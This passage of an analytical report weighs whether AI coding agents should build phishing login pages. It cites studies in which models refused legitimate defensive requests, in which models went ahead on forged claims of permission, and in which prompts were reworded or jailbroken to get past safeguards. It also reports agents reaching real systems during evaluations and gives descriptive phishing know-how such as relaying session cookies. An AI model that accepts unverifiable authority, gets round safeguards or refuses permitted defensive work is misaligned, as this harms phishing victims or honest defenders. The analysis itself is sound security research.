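| Mistral | 4 | 1 of 20 | 31% (one model) |
| Llama | 5 | 0 of 25 | None |
| Nova | 3 | 0 of 15 | None |

The Gemini models were the most reliable, but some GPT models made the closest copies. GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex scored above 90%, and no model outside the GPT family scored above 31%. Because the scale is relative, a score of 100% doesn't mean a perfect copy. Comparing pixels could also penalise a page that would fool a visitor but is laid out slightly differently. Neither measure shows whether the page captured passwords.

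Sixteen of the 37 models never displayed a page, mostly for reasons other than refusal. Malloy and Bissyande write in their method description that no model refused, but they report in their results that two did. Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 judged the request dangerous and stopped before creating any files. The second account fits the data better, since Claude Opus 4.5 used only about 500 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), while every other Claude model used at least 370,000.

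The other 14 models mainly failed at the programming. The Llama models, for example, tended to describe how to build the site without building it. Many of the sites that didn't run needed only small changes, so a user with a little programming skill could have fixed some of them.

In the study, most of the models attempted the copy for someone who claimed to teach a course. Every version of the request included that claim, so the results can't show how much it helped. Some models might have copied the site for anybody, and the results don't distinguish them from models that were persuaded by the claim. Malloy and Bissyande also wondered whether some models had recognised the danger and deliberately written bad code, but running times and counts of commands can't show whether they did. The two refusals aren't evidence of good judgement about who was asking, since a real instructor would presumably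 have been refused too.

All of these models are older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In October 2026, Ji and colleagues published a much larger test, which also included several older models. They sent about 30,000 prompts to 14 models, asking for imitations of Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and the bank Wells Fargo, and got some output 96.8% of the time. They reworded many prompts to get past safeguards, so an ordinary request might fail more often.

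GPT-5 refused the most in that test, declining 24% of the prompts about Wells Fargo and 12% of those about Facebook. When it did respond, it usually produced a generic login page, and only 3% of its Wells Fargo pages displayed the bank's name. A generic page is less useful to a thief, and the model can produce one without working out who is asking. But an insurer's security manager would get the same page.

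### What models do with a claim of permission

A model can't check a user's claim to have permission. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) tested a similar claim, that the user was one of the model's developers. ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and Mistral replied that they couldn't verify this from the conversation alone, and Llama 3.2 didn't accept it either. The models had no staff records or credentials to consult. They would be equally unable to check a security manager's claim that the directors had approved a phishing exercise, but they would still have to decide whether to help.

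Some older models seem to have counted claims of authorisation against the user. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams made while defending computer systems in a US college competition. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned permission or the defenders' role, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded the first group to remove these mentions, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models may have learned to treat such statements as a warning sign because attackers often make them up.

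More recent agents have made the opposite mistake. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on attacking websites, a different task from phishing that raises the same question of permission. The sites belonged to real organisations in government, healthcare, electricity and transport, and the researchers had added vulnerable pages of their own. They wanted each agent to look at the site, recognise it as real and refuse, which happened in 18 of 800 attempts. Six of the eight models refused 5% of the time or less.

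When the researchers asked the models why they had gone ahead, they most often cited the prompt's statements about permission and the limits of the assignment. In a separate set of planning tasks, 69% of the explanations mentioned a defensive purpose that the prompt hadn't stated. These explanations may not give the real reasons for the models' behaviour, but they at least suggest that official-sounding wording is enough for a model to go ahead.

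Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both kinds of case wrong. It refused every time the researchers put a harmless practice server behind a real organisation's address, and it never refused in 100 attempts on the realistic sites. Claude Opus 4.5 asked for documents proving permission, but only when the researchers questioned it afterwards. Jones and colleagues weren't reassured, because anyone can easily forge such documents.

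These two studies tested different models with different requests, so the gap between their refusal rates doesn't measure a trend. This problem is common in the field. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen separate public collections of test requests.

Real attackers also lie about having permission. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

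Someone who gives an agent false information may believe it is true. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude reached real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. Phishing tests carry a similar risk because a contractor may mistakenly believe that a client's approval covers everyone involved. The contractor who copied NGP VAN's login page in 2018 may have believed this.

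### Judging the work and ignoring the explanation

A model that can't check the user's explanation might do better to ignore it, as *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) recommends. The paper describes two requests for identical actions, one with an openly malicious introduction. Three leading models refused that request and carried out the other, although both would have done the same damage.

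Their alternative is to rate the technical content of a request on five points:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much expertise the work takes
- how much it could help defenders
- how often legitimate users ask for it

By these criteria, a working copy of a bank's login page would probably count as a meaningful contribution to an attack, because building it is much of the technical work, though the attacker must still find a server and send the messages. Building one takes little expertise by the standards of computer security. Such a page has some value to defenders, but few legitimate users need one.

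By design, the thief and the security manager would get the same ratings and therefore the same answer. The method can't distinguish between them and only helps an AI company choose a consistent policy for both. Linder and colleagues also suggest that companies could set more permissive policies for verified users, which would bring back the checks on customers.

A model can also consider what its own actions would lead to, not just the request. *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine coding agents on about 2,200 requests, written for the study, that would cause real harm but whose wording didn't reveal a harmful aim. The agents' performance varied widely between areas of security. A safeguard that checked each step as the agent worked caught significantly more of the harmful cases than judging the opening request did, but it still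 missed a fair number.

Checking every step requires letting the agent start work, so Xu and colleagues tried a rehearsal in which the model first imagines the actions it would take and their likely consequences. This kept a meaningful part of the improvement without running any code.

A rehearsal should help when innocent-looking steps add up to something plainly destructive, but it is less useful for a phishing page. An agent that imagines copying the insurer's login page can foresee a page that looks like the insurer's and receives passwords. It would foresee this whether the manager or the thief had asked, unless the manager wanted a page that discards the passwords. The harm comes from sending the link to people who haven't agreed to a test, and a thief can do that without the agent's help.

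### How much a claim is worth, and how much a proof

Suppose 1,000 people ask a coding agent for a phishing page and 100 of them are thieves. If 95% of the honest users and 90% of the thieves say they have permission, 855 honest users and 90 thieves make the claim. Thieves then make up 9.5% of those who claim permission, compared with 10% of everyone who asked. An agent that believed every claim would do little better than one that never asked for a reason.

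An agent that helped only users who said they had permission would turn away ten thieves, but also 45 honest users who hadn't thought to mention it. Even this small benefit would disappear once those thieves learned to claim permission too.

Now suppose the company asks for proof that the user controls a relevant internet domain, as phishing-simulation platforms do. If 70% of the honest users and 1% of the thieves can supply it, 630 honest people and one thief pass. Thieves are now about 0.16% of those who get a page, but 270 honest people are refused.

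Bayes' theorem gives the general rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. The new odds that a requester is a thief equal the starting odds, here 1 to 9, multiplied by the ratio of the thieves' pass rate to the honest users' pass rate. For the claim, that ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.95, or about 0.95, so the odds barely change. For the proof, it is 0.01 divided by 0.70, or one seventieth, so the odds fall to 1 to 630.

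The domain check would still work well if thieves were much more common. If half the requesters were thieves, they would make up about 49% of those claiming permission but only 1.4% of those who passed the check. This is useful because nobody outside the AI companies knows what share of the people asking for phishing pages are thieves, and the companies may not know either.

All these figures are invented, and the 1% is the most worrying because it depends on which domain the user has to control. Anyone can cheaply register a new domain and prove that they control it. If the agent accepted any domain, perhaps 60% of the thieves would do this. Sixty thieves and 630 honest users would then pass, so thieves would be 8.7% of the people who got a page, which is hardly better than if the agent took users at their word.

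### Platforms deliver the test, agents hand over the code

A phishing platform can, without much danger, accept any domain a customer verifies, because it sends the messages itself and only to addresses at that domain. A thief who verifies a newly registered domain can't use the platform to reach victims, because nobody else has an address there.

A coding agent has no such limit, which is the main reason the platforms' experience doesn't transfer directly. The agent gives the user a folder of code. Even if the user proved control of the insurer's domain when they made the request, they can still use the page on the insurer's customers afterwards.

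The difference also matters for honest users who later lose their permission. When a consultant's contract ends, the client can stop further tests on some platforms by deleting its domain record. The client has no such control over a phishing page that a coding agent wrote, and the consultant keeps the page even if the AI company closes the consultant's account.

Telling the agent to build pages only for approved tests, or to contact only approved systems, doesn't solve this. *Agentic Security* (2026) calls such an instruction "a request, not a control". A model may respond differently on another run, lose track of the instruction in a long session, or follow contrary instructions hidden in a website it reads. *Agentic Security* recommends enforcing important limits with software outside the model. On a phishing platform, such software blocks messages to unverified domains. Once a user has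 downloaded a phishing page, the AI company has no software that can block its use.

A coding agent could make the domain check more useful by applying it to the company whose page it copies. If the manager wants a copy of the insurer's own login page, a record at the insurer's domain shows that somebody with access to the insurer's systems is involved. Few outside thieves could create that record, so the 1% in the calculation becomes believable. The check would also address whether the imitated company consents, which platforms don't verify.

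But this version blocks the red team that wants to copy a bank's page for a test at the insurer, even if its contract with the insurer is sound. It also doesn't stop a dishonest employee who has access to the insurer's domain settings. And it can't tie the finished code to the insurer, because a user with some skill can change a page's name and logo.

Some AI companies keep more control than this. Lovable can host the sites its AI builds, so it can take down a phishing page as long as the page stays on its servers. This is closer to how a phishing platform works, though Lovable still doesn't decide who receives the link.

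### What the agent can see

Coding agents have one advantage over older tools in that they see which company the user wants to imitate, often see the rest of the project, and may see what the user does next. Fortra may know a great deal about a company that buys Cobalt Strike, but it doesn't normally watch the customer choose a target. Gophish's developers don't even know who their users are.

The company named in the request is the easiest evidence to use. If the account belongs to the insurer whose page is to be copied, the request is consistent with authorised testing. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because consultants and red teams routinely work on other companies' pages. The agent might reasonably be more careful with banks than with social networks, as GPT-5 apparently was, because a thief could steal more, but the type of company is little evidence of whether this user is a thief.

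Jones and colleagues want agents to examine the target themselves rather than rely on the user's description. Before attacking a website, for example, an agent could check the site's security certificate and contents to find out whether it is a real service or a practice server. This makes sense when the target is a computer. In phishing, the targets are people who will receive a link later, so the agent has nothing about them to examine. It can look at the page it is supposed to copy, but a bank's public login page looks the same to an authorised tester as to an attacker.

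The project's files can be more revealing. If they contain the source code of the insurer's real login system and several years of changes by its developers, the user is probably one of those developers or has the company's cooperation. An outside thief would find that hard to fake. A letter of approval in the same folder is much weaker evidence, because the thief could write one in minutes or ask the agent to.

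The page's design is partial evidence of whether a request is authorised. A trainer would want a page that discards whatever visitors type and tells them they have just failed a test. Such a page is also less useful to a thief, whatever the user intends, although a thief who can program could change it to save what visitors type.

Files can also point to fraud. A list of strangers' personal email addresses next to a copied bank page would be hard to explain as a staff phishing exercise. So would code that sends passwords to an anonymous messaging account, although a red team copying a criminal group's methods might have a reason for it. Such evidence is worth acting on, but its absence means much less, because a careful thief will keep the list somewhere else.

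Later requests have the same weakness, and they also come too late for the agent to withhold the page. If the user asks for a login page on Monday and an email to the bank's customers on Tuesday, the agent can refuse to write the email, but the user already has the page.

It isn't clear how well models connect one request with the next. *Script Kiddie Uplift* tested ten models from around mid-2025 on eight attacks within reach of a beginner, and found that they rarely refused when the user worked through an attack step by step. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, got a more mixed result with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using questions from a public security forum. The models gave full help 74.2% of the time when asked directly, but only 57.2% of the time when a series of smaller requests led up to the same question.

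Some of the new refusals seem to have come from following the conversation. Of the answers that changed from full help to refusal, 54.3% referred to something earlier in the dialogue, compared with 4.7% of the answers that stayed helpful. But the models also became more reluctant to answer harmless questions, giving full help in 199 of 200 direct attempts but only 180 of 200 after the longer conversation. The effect also varied by model, with two of the eight becoming more helpful.

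Earlier turns can also mislead a model. Yang and colleagues took 50 questions whose purpose was ambiguous and began the conversations with replies they had invented for the model. The models gave full help 75.3% of the time when asked directly, 57.8% after an invented refusal and 81.0% after an invented acceptance, although the user's permission was the same in each case. An agent that reads the whole conversation has more evidence, but it may be influenced by parts that are irrelevant to whether the test is authorised.

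The AI company has more evidence than the agent has in one session, because it can compare an account's activity over weeks or months. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The total doesn't show how many accounts it missed, or how many of the 832 involved phishing.

A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows the strength and limits of this kind of monitoring. A group whose methods were consistent with Russian state espionage used Claude to develop a phishing platform that imitated government organisations. It also used AI to choose and register domains, set up hosting and send the messages. A request to copy one ministry's login page might have passed for an authorised test, but Anthropic could see plans and live operations against more than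 20 organisations, which honest work would not easily explain. Anthropic disrupted the group and shared its findings with the authorities and other companies. By then the group had taken email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.

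## What do attackers lose when a tool is restricted?

A thief whom a coding agent turns away may give up, or may get a phishing page elsewhere but lose time, money or quality. How much good the refusal does depends on the size of that loss. Nobody seems to have measured it for phishing pages, but researchers have tracked which security tools criminals use, and one company that vets the buyers of its tool has spent several years trying to stop criminals from using it.

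### Which groups use free security tools

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, tried to bring data to the dispute over publishing attack tools. He compiled leading open-source tools with various settings and searched millions of malware samples for the resulting patterns of machine code, as he explains in *The OST map*. A match suggests that the malware's author borrowed from the tool, even if no investigator had noticed. According to PortSwigger, he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 from security companies' reports, for a total of 109, though Information Security Buzz (2020) put the total at 129.

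In *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware*, Litvak (2020) found that attackers at every skill level used borrowed code. The weakest groups pasted it in with little understanding and often forgot to remove text that revealed its origin. More skilled groups, mostly ordinary cybercriminals, could adapt the tools, and the best built them into their own software. Litvak says unsophisticated groups use free tools for abilities they couldn't develop themselves, while advanced groups use them to save effort for other things. If the tools disappeared, unsophisticated groups might have to stop, and advanced groups would have to spend more effort.

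Even a government's hackers can lose some anonymity when a tool is restricted. The espionage group Turla had spent two years using Metasploit, a free collection of attack code, for the first stage of its break-ins. Litvak told PortSwigger that when an attempt failed, the victim found only traces of a tool anybody could have used. Turla could surely have written its own tool, but it would have been easier to recognise.

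Litvak also reviewed thousands of security companies' reports dating back to 2015 and found that references to open-source attack tools were rising steadily. Attackers were probably using the tools more, although companies may also have become better at recognising them. Litvak was ambivalent about publishing such tools, partly because he knew of no hard data on the benefits.

His own work is some evidence that defenders benefit when attackers borrow code, because it makes the attackers easier to find. Intezer searched for one popular library and found tools belonging to the North Korean group Lazarus that hardly any antivirus product detected. If groups had to write everything themselves, their work would take longer, but defenders could no longer find them this way.

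Hilt and Zahravi of Trend Micro later started from the tools themselves in *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States*, with 1,949 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They dropped the unpopular ones, which left 1,122. A language model then read each project's description and picked out 292 that looked useful for attacks. Hilt and Zahravi found signs of interest in 72 of these on criminal forums, including at least a dozen phishing kits.

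The 72 are a shortlist for Trend Micro's analysts, and talk on a forum isn't proof of use. But Hilt and Zahravi also describe a real campaign in which criminals targeted companies' email accounts by sending victims to a phishing page run with Gretzky's Evilginx. They counted new GitHub projects about phishing too, which rose from 540 in 2018 to 2,519 in 2023, though a project on that topic could equally be a phishing detector.

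The time between publication and criminal use varied a lot in their examples. People began sharing one tool for running hidden programs on Linux in November 2021, and the first public report of an attack with it came 20 months later, in July 2023. Researchers presented a method of disguising malware on Windows in December 2017, and a ransomware author was using it within about four months, by April 2018. So Fussell's argument that defenders used to have time before attackers caught up is right about some techniques and doubtful about others.

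Established criminals also tend to use many tools at once. SC Media's *What one threat group's work tells us* describes a Ryuk ransomware attack that took 15 steps from first infection to ransom demand. The attackers used Cobalt Strike, two free password-recovery tools and several ordinary programs for managing office networks. Losing one of these tools would have inconvenienced them, but it probably wouldn't have stopped them from operating.

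### Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike comes closest to a trial of restriction. Its seller, Fortra, vetted buyers, but criminals used cracked copies of older versions. By 2023, Microsoft had linked ransomware associated with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. Groups acting for the governments of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran also used cracked copies.

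On 31 March 2023 a US federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share warnings, to disrupt the criminals' servers. The three could then notify internet providers and national response teams, who helped take the servers offline. Microsoft said at the time that it fully expected the criminals to try again.

In early 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The partners had seized more than 200 domains. The average time between finding a server and getting it taken down was under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. In July 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency had also led an international operation that reported 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and 593 of those addresses went offline.

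These figures measure the effect of enforcement. Fortra was already vetting its customers while criminals were attacking hospitals with cracked copies, so vetting can't explain a fall that began afterwards. Vetting presumably stopped some criminals from buying a licence, and it left the others with old versions and no technical support. But Fortra doesn't say how many applicants failed its checks, or how many of them then found a cracked copy. The tool dates from 2012 and Fortra bought it only in 2020, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, so old versions had plenty of time to spread.

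Vetting and licensing did help enforcement in one way. The court case included copyright claims, which Fortra could bring because it had never licensed these users. The developer of a free tool has already given everyone permission to copy it, so could not bring such a claim against an attacker for copying it.

The 80% figure comes from Fortra, which doesn't explain how it counted. Emily Austin, an outside researcher at the internet-scanning company Censys, is less enthusiastic. She wrote in Information Security Buzz that the 2023 action reportedly removed about 1,000 servers, or a quarter of the cracked copies then online, and that attackers often rebuild after a takedown. Both accounts can be true if the later, automated takedowns caused most of the fall, but sustaining the fall would then depend on Fortra and its partners continuing to pay for those takedowns.

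### Whether attackers changed tools

A fall in cracked copies helps victims only if criminals haven't found an equally good replacement. Three companies that track the servers criminals use to control infected computers have published relevant counts: Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), and Spamhaus' two half-yearly reports, *Botnet Threat Update Jul – Dec 2025* and *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026). The main alternative in these counts is Sliver, a free, open-source tool for the same job.

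| Source and period | What it counted | Cobalt Strike | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future, 2025 | Control servers linked to offensive security tools | More than half, down from about two-thirds in 2024 | Metasploit over 10%, and several smaller tools growing |
| Bridewell, 2025 | Internet addresses over the year | More than 6,000, the most of any tool | Sliver second |
| Spamhaus, second half of 2025 | Botnet control servers | First, with 20% of the 20 commonest families | Remote-access malware gaining |
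| Spamhaus, first half of 2026 | Botnet control servers | Lost first place | Sliver first, up 58% |

The counts differ on how far Cobalt Strike has declined, and all of them have problems. Recorded Future warns that it keeps adding tools to its list, which reduces Cobalt Strike's share even if nobody stops using it. It also believes most of these tools have both legitimate and criminal users, so some of the servers presumably belong to red teams. Faster takedowns could increase a yearly count of addresses even while making attackers' work harder, because an attacker who loses a server every two weeks and rebuilds it each time goes through 26 addresses in a year. Bridewell's count of 6,000 addresses and the reported 80% fall could therefore both be right.

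Even so, the Spamhaus result is hard to dismiss, because Sliver grew by 58% in the first half of 2026 even though Spamhaus saw 30% fewer control servers overall. Silent Push, another security company, has found criminals taking up AdaptixC2, which is also free. Some users of cracked copies of Cobalt Strike have probably moved to tools that anyone can get without being vetted. But Sliver has other attractions, and some of its users may never have tried Cobalt Strike, so the crackdown may not have caused the whole change.

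Not every attacker has switched to other tools. Silent Push's *No Place to Hide* describes a ransomware criminal who was still using Cobalt Strike in February 2026. The criminal's copies carried a distinctive watermark, and Silent Push linked a Cobalt Strike server to the criminal about ten weeks before another company described it publicly.

What interests me about this history is how slow the change was.

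Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike stayed popular for years after the court order, even though Sliver was free the whole time. Recorded Future attributes this partly to Cobalt Strike's ease of use, its many functions and how many criminals already know it. Attackers who switch tools are slowed by having to learn a new one. This delay doesn't apply to phishing pages, because a thief has almost nothing to learn before using a fake login page from a different supplier.

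### Renting a phishing operation

Attackers' most convenient alternative is often a phishing-as-a-service operation. Bordjiba's *Uncloaking VoidProxy* describes one that Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, found attacking its customers. VoidProxy imitates the Microsoft and Google login pages and runs the servers for its customers, who use a control panel to set up campaigns, watch victims arrive and collect stolen data. It also screens visitors and shows automated security scanners only a harmless welcome page.

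VoidProxy can get into accounts that a static copy of a login page can't. Suppose an employee logs in to a Microsoft account with a password and a six-digit code from a phone. A static copy records both, but the code soon expires, so the thief has to use it quickly. VoidProxy sits between the employee and the real site, and passes the password and code to Microsoft as the employee types them. Microsoft accepts the login and sends back a session cookie, the small file that keeps a browser signed in. VoidProxy copies the cookie, and the thief can then use the account without logging in.

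This defeats codes sent by text message and codes from authenticator apps, but not phishing-resistant logins such as passkeys and hardware security keys. In all the attacks Okta saw, users with a phishing-resistant login couldn't sign in through VoidProxy and got a warning. Okta sells such a login method, but the result is what you'd expect from the design.

A thief targeting the insurer's employees may therefore do better with a rented service like VoidProxy than with a coding agent's copy of a login page. Many companies have their staff sign in through Microsoft or Google, and VoidProxy already covers those accounts, including ones that pass through Okta. But the insurer's customers sign in on its own website, which a service aimed at Microsoft and Google accounts doesn't imitate, so a coding agent's copy of that site's login page would still save the thief work.

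Attackers can also steal passwords without a phishing page by using infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and session cookies from an infected computer. They rent these programs much as they rent phishing services. Recorded Future calls infostealers the main way attackers got into systems in 2025.

Police action against infostealers suggests what to expect from action against phishing services, because the businesses are so similar. After an operation against Lumma, a leading infostealer, Vidar and other rivals partly filled the gap, and Lumma itself proved resilient. Bridewell found short-term declines after several such operations but describes the general pattern as "rotation rather than eradication". Customers of a closed service lose their current campaign and perhaps some money, then subscribe to another service.

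Defenders can also try to have individual phishing pages taken down. KELA's *Vibe Coding* (2026) says that hosting companies and domain sellers act on most of KELA's takedown requests within hours. KELA, which sells this service, concedes that a phishing page may be online for only a few hours anyway, and that nobody can have a domain removed just because it resembles a brand. The request has to include evidence of harm, which someone must collect while the page is still up.

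### Phishing sites built with AI

Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (2025) compared how much three AI products would help a beginner with a phishing campaign against Microsoft users. Guardio, a security company, put each product through the same branching script and awarded it up to 380 points for its help, based on whether it complied and how useful the result was. Guardio then converted the points to a reversed scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means the most resistance to abuse. ChatGPT scored 8, Claude 4.3 and Lovable 1.8. If the conversion was proportional, ChatGPT earned about 76 of the 380 points, Claude about 217 and Lovable about 312.

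The scores reflect both a product's willingness to help and its features. In the part of the test about putting a page online, Lovable got 19 of 20 points for helpfulness, Claude 11 and ChatGPT 4. Lovable hosts what it builds for every customer, so it would have scored high there even with much stricter rules about content. The result still matters to victims, whether the help came from lax rules or a convenient design.

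The ranking from Guardio's April 2025 test hasn't lasted. In the Malloy and Bissyande study less than a year later, some GPT models made the closest copies, and one of the two models that refused was a Claude model. Lovable has since published rules against fake login pages. A buyer or regulator who relied on the 2025 scores today would be misinformed about GPT, Claude and Lovable.

Several security companies have found AI-built phishing sites in use outside of tests. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, detected two in May 2025 made with an AI website builder it doesn't name. One offered a free coupon and the other gift cards. Neither collected passwords itself, but both linked to sites that did. Unit 42 called the attacks made with such builders rudimentary and doubted that they would fool most people.

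Later examples look better. After Unit 42's two sites, Okta found that attackers were using v0 to imitate real sign-in pages. In September 2026 KELA reported several accurate copies of a government agency's login page, made with Lovable to steal personal information. The attackers had put the copies at newly registered addresses resembling the real one but left Lovable's logo as the browser tab icon, which is how KELA identified the tool.

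The known cases must be an undercount, because a more careful thief would have changed the icon. Proofpoint reported the largest available figure, tens of thousands of malicious Lovable addresses. According to KELA, these included pages that steal login codes or card details and pages that empty cryptocurrency wallets. However, a single campaign can use many addresses, and the figure doesn't show how many of the people behind them could have built the pages by hand.

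Code assistants accounted for only 0.3% in Unit 42's breakdown of the AI services that criminals misused for phishing, but this may only mean that their misuse is hard to see. Website generators accounted for about 40% and writing assistants for 30%. In the cases Unit 42 describes, the phishing pages were on the AI services' own platforms, and the pages on writing assistants showed no clear sign of AI. Criminals were using those services as free hosting. A code assistant normally gives its user files, which then go online somewhere else with nothing to connect them to the assistant.

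Data from 2026 suggests that AI has mostly made existing criminals faster. Recorded Future (2026) reported in September that attackers who used AI with malware in the first half of the year mainly added it to their existing methods and seldom ran fully autonomous attacks. Bridewell reached a similar conclusion about 2025. KELA gives more weight to beginners, arguing that building a phishing page "no longer filters out the people who cannot code". These claims can both be true, since a beginner who makes one phishing page with Lovable wouldn't appear in a study of malware.

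### Trials of AI-written messages

The best experiments on AI and phishing test messages rather than pages. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) sent emails to 112 volunteers. Between 19% and 28% clicked the link in a generic phishing email, compared with 30% to 44% for one written by GPT and 69% to 79% for one that people designed using a method called the V-Triad.

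A year later the gap had closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 101 volunteers got either a generic scam email or a personalized one. The click rate was 12% for generic emails, 54% for emails by human experts, and 54% for emails that an AI system wrote after researching each recipient online by itself. Letting a person step in to improve the AI's work raised the rate only to 56%. The AI's research was accurate and useful for 88% of the volunteers.

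Comparing the two trials is risky because they used different people and emails, and the human experts' rate also fell. But the rate for AI-written emails was about one and a half times the generic rate in the first trial and four and a half times in the second.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked at least one link. They all knew they were in a study about email and got up to three messages within a few days, so they may have been unusually alert. The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written phishing works on some older people, but not that it works better than human-written phishing.

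In this trial, volunteers who clicked went straight to an explanation, so nobody found out how many would have gone on to type a password. That depends partly on the page, since a clumsy one may put off people whom a good email persuaded to click. A thief can now get a convincing personal email for almost nothing but still needs a page to send people to. If AI has made the emails cheap, the custom page could become the scarcer part of an attack on a small target, and refusing to build it would do more good than it did when both were expensive.

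### Substitutes for a hosted coding agent

A hosted AI model is easier to keep from criminals than Cobalt Strike was, because it stays on the company's servers and customers have no copy to crack. If a criminal steals a customer's account, the company can close it in minutes, without a court order or help from providers in 27 countries. The company can also change what the model refuses for all users at once, whereas old versions of Cobalt Strike are still in use.

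This control covers only one company's model, so the thief can try a competitor's. Guardio's scores show how much competing models have differed. One company's refusal may do little while another company's model builds the page in a minute. A refusal does more as other companies adopt the same policy, so the last lenient company to become strict would probably prevent more harm than the first.

Even then, attackers would still have open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and run, so there is no account to close and no one monitoring the requests. They are like a leaked copy of Cobalt Strike, except that they were released on purpose. If an open-weight model refuses to build a phishing page, its user can keep trying for as long as they like.

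These models are better substitutes for some jobs than for others. Heiding and Lermen found that open-weight DeepSeek and Llama models were much more likely to write phishing emails than GPT-5 or Claude. Building a working site is harder, and the Llama models in the Malloy and Bissyande study never produced a page that displayed. That study is from early 2026, and a login page is simple software, so this weakness probably won't last long. Running a large model also takes suitable hardware or a rented server, which will put off some beginners.

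Whether a refusal matters therefore depends on who is asking and whom they want to deceive. Nobody has measured attackers' losses directly, so the table gives judgements for four kinds of attacker, based on the evidence above.

| Attacker | Likely substitute | What a refusal costs the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A novice after the customers of a large bank | A kit or a rented service | Some money, and the trouble of finding a seller |
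| A novice after the customers of a mid-sized insurer | A more lenient AI builder, an open-weight model or a hired programmer | Possibly the whole attack |
| A criminal who can program | Their own code, or an altered kit | Hours for each page |
| An organised group or a government | Its own developers, rented services or stolen passwords | Some speed and scale |

A refusal is most likely to stop novices, but they may not do most of the damage. Even with a perfect page, a novice still has to run the rest of the campaign and turn stolen passwords into money, and many will fail. An organised group that saves a few hours on each page can use them to attack another target. The espionage group that Anthropic disrupted could perhaps have built its phishing platform without AI, though more slowly.

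Even when a refusal doesn't prevent a criminal's next attack, the delay could prevent many later ones if each attack needs a new page. Suppose copying a page takes five hours by hand, or 15 minutes of attention with a coding agent. In a 40-hour week, a criminal could make eight pages by hand or 160 with the agent. Few criminals have a use for 160 pages a week, but one who attacks small companies one after another might, because each company needs its own page and no kit includes them.

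## What do refusals and checks cost defenders?

If an agent refuses to copy a login page, an honest tester has to spend the same five hours copying it by hand as a criminal would. The more often agents refuse legitimate work, the more honest people lose that time. How much their organisations lose depends on how useful a custom phishing page would have been, and for staff training it seems to add very little.

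### Refusals in Claude Code

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how it handles security requests in Claude Code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes two sets of 61 requests. The first contains requests that violate the company's usage policy, such as writing malware or software for monitoring someone without consent. The second contains requests that sound sensitive but are permitted, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities or analysing the output of a penetration test. Anthropic sends each request ten times and counts how often the model refuses the malicious requests and how often it helps with the permitted ones.

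The table combines the June results from that card, the September results Anthropic published for Mythos 5.1, and the October results Anthropic (2026) added to its Transparency Hub.

| Published | Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests helped with |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 97.3% |
| June 2026 | Mythos Preview | 96.2% | 89.2% |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
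| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% |
| September 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| September 2026 | Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| October 2026 | Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 88.7% |
| October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 98.9% |

The trade-off is clearest between Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview refused about 20 percentage points more of the malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6 did, and helped with about 8 points fewer of the permitted ones. In a set of 1,000 similar requests, 100 of them malicious, Mythos Preview would refuse about 20 more malicious requests and help with about 74 fewer permitted ones.

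Whether the stricter model is worth using depends on the same invented costs as before. At $200 for each honest person turned away, it costs defenders about $14,700. If each malicious request would have added $20,000 to victims' losses, the stricter model prevents about $392,000 in losses. If criminals have a good substitute and the agent's help would add only $400 per request, it prevents about $7,800, which is less than it costs defenders.

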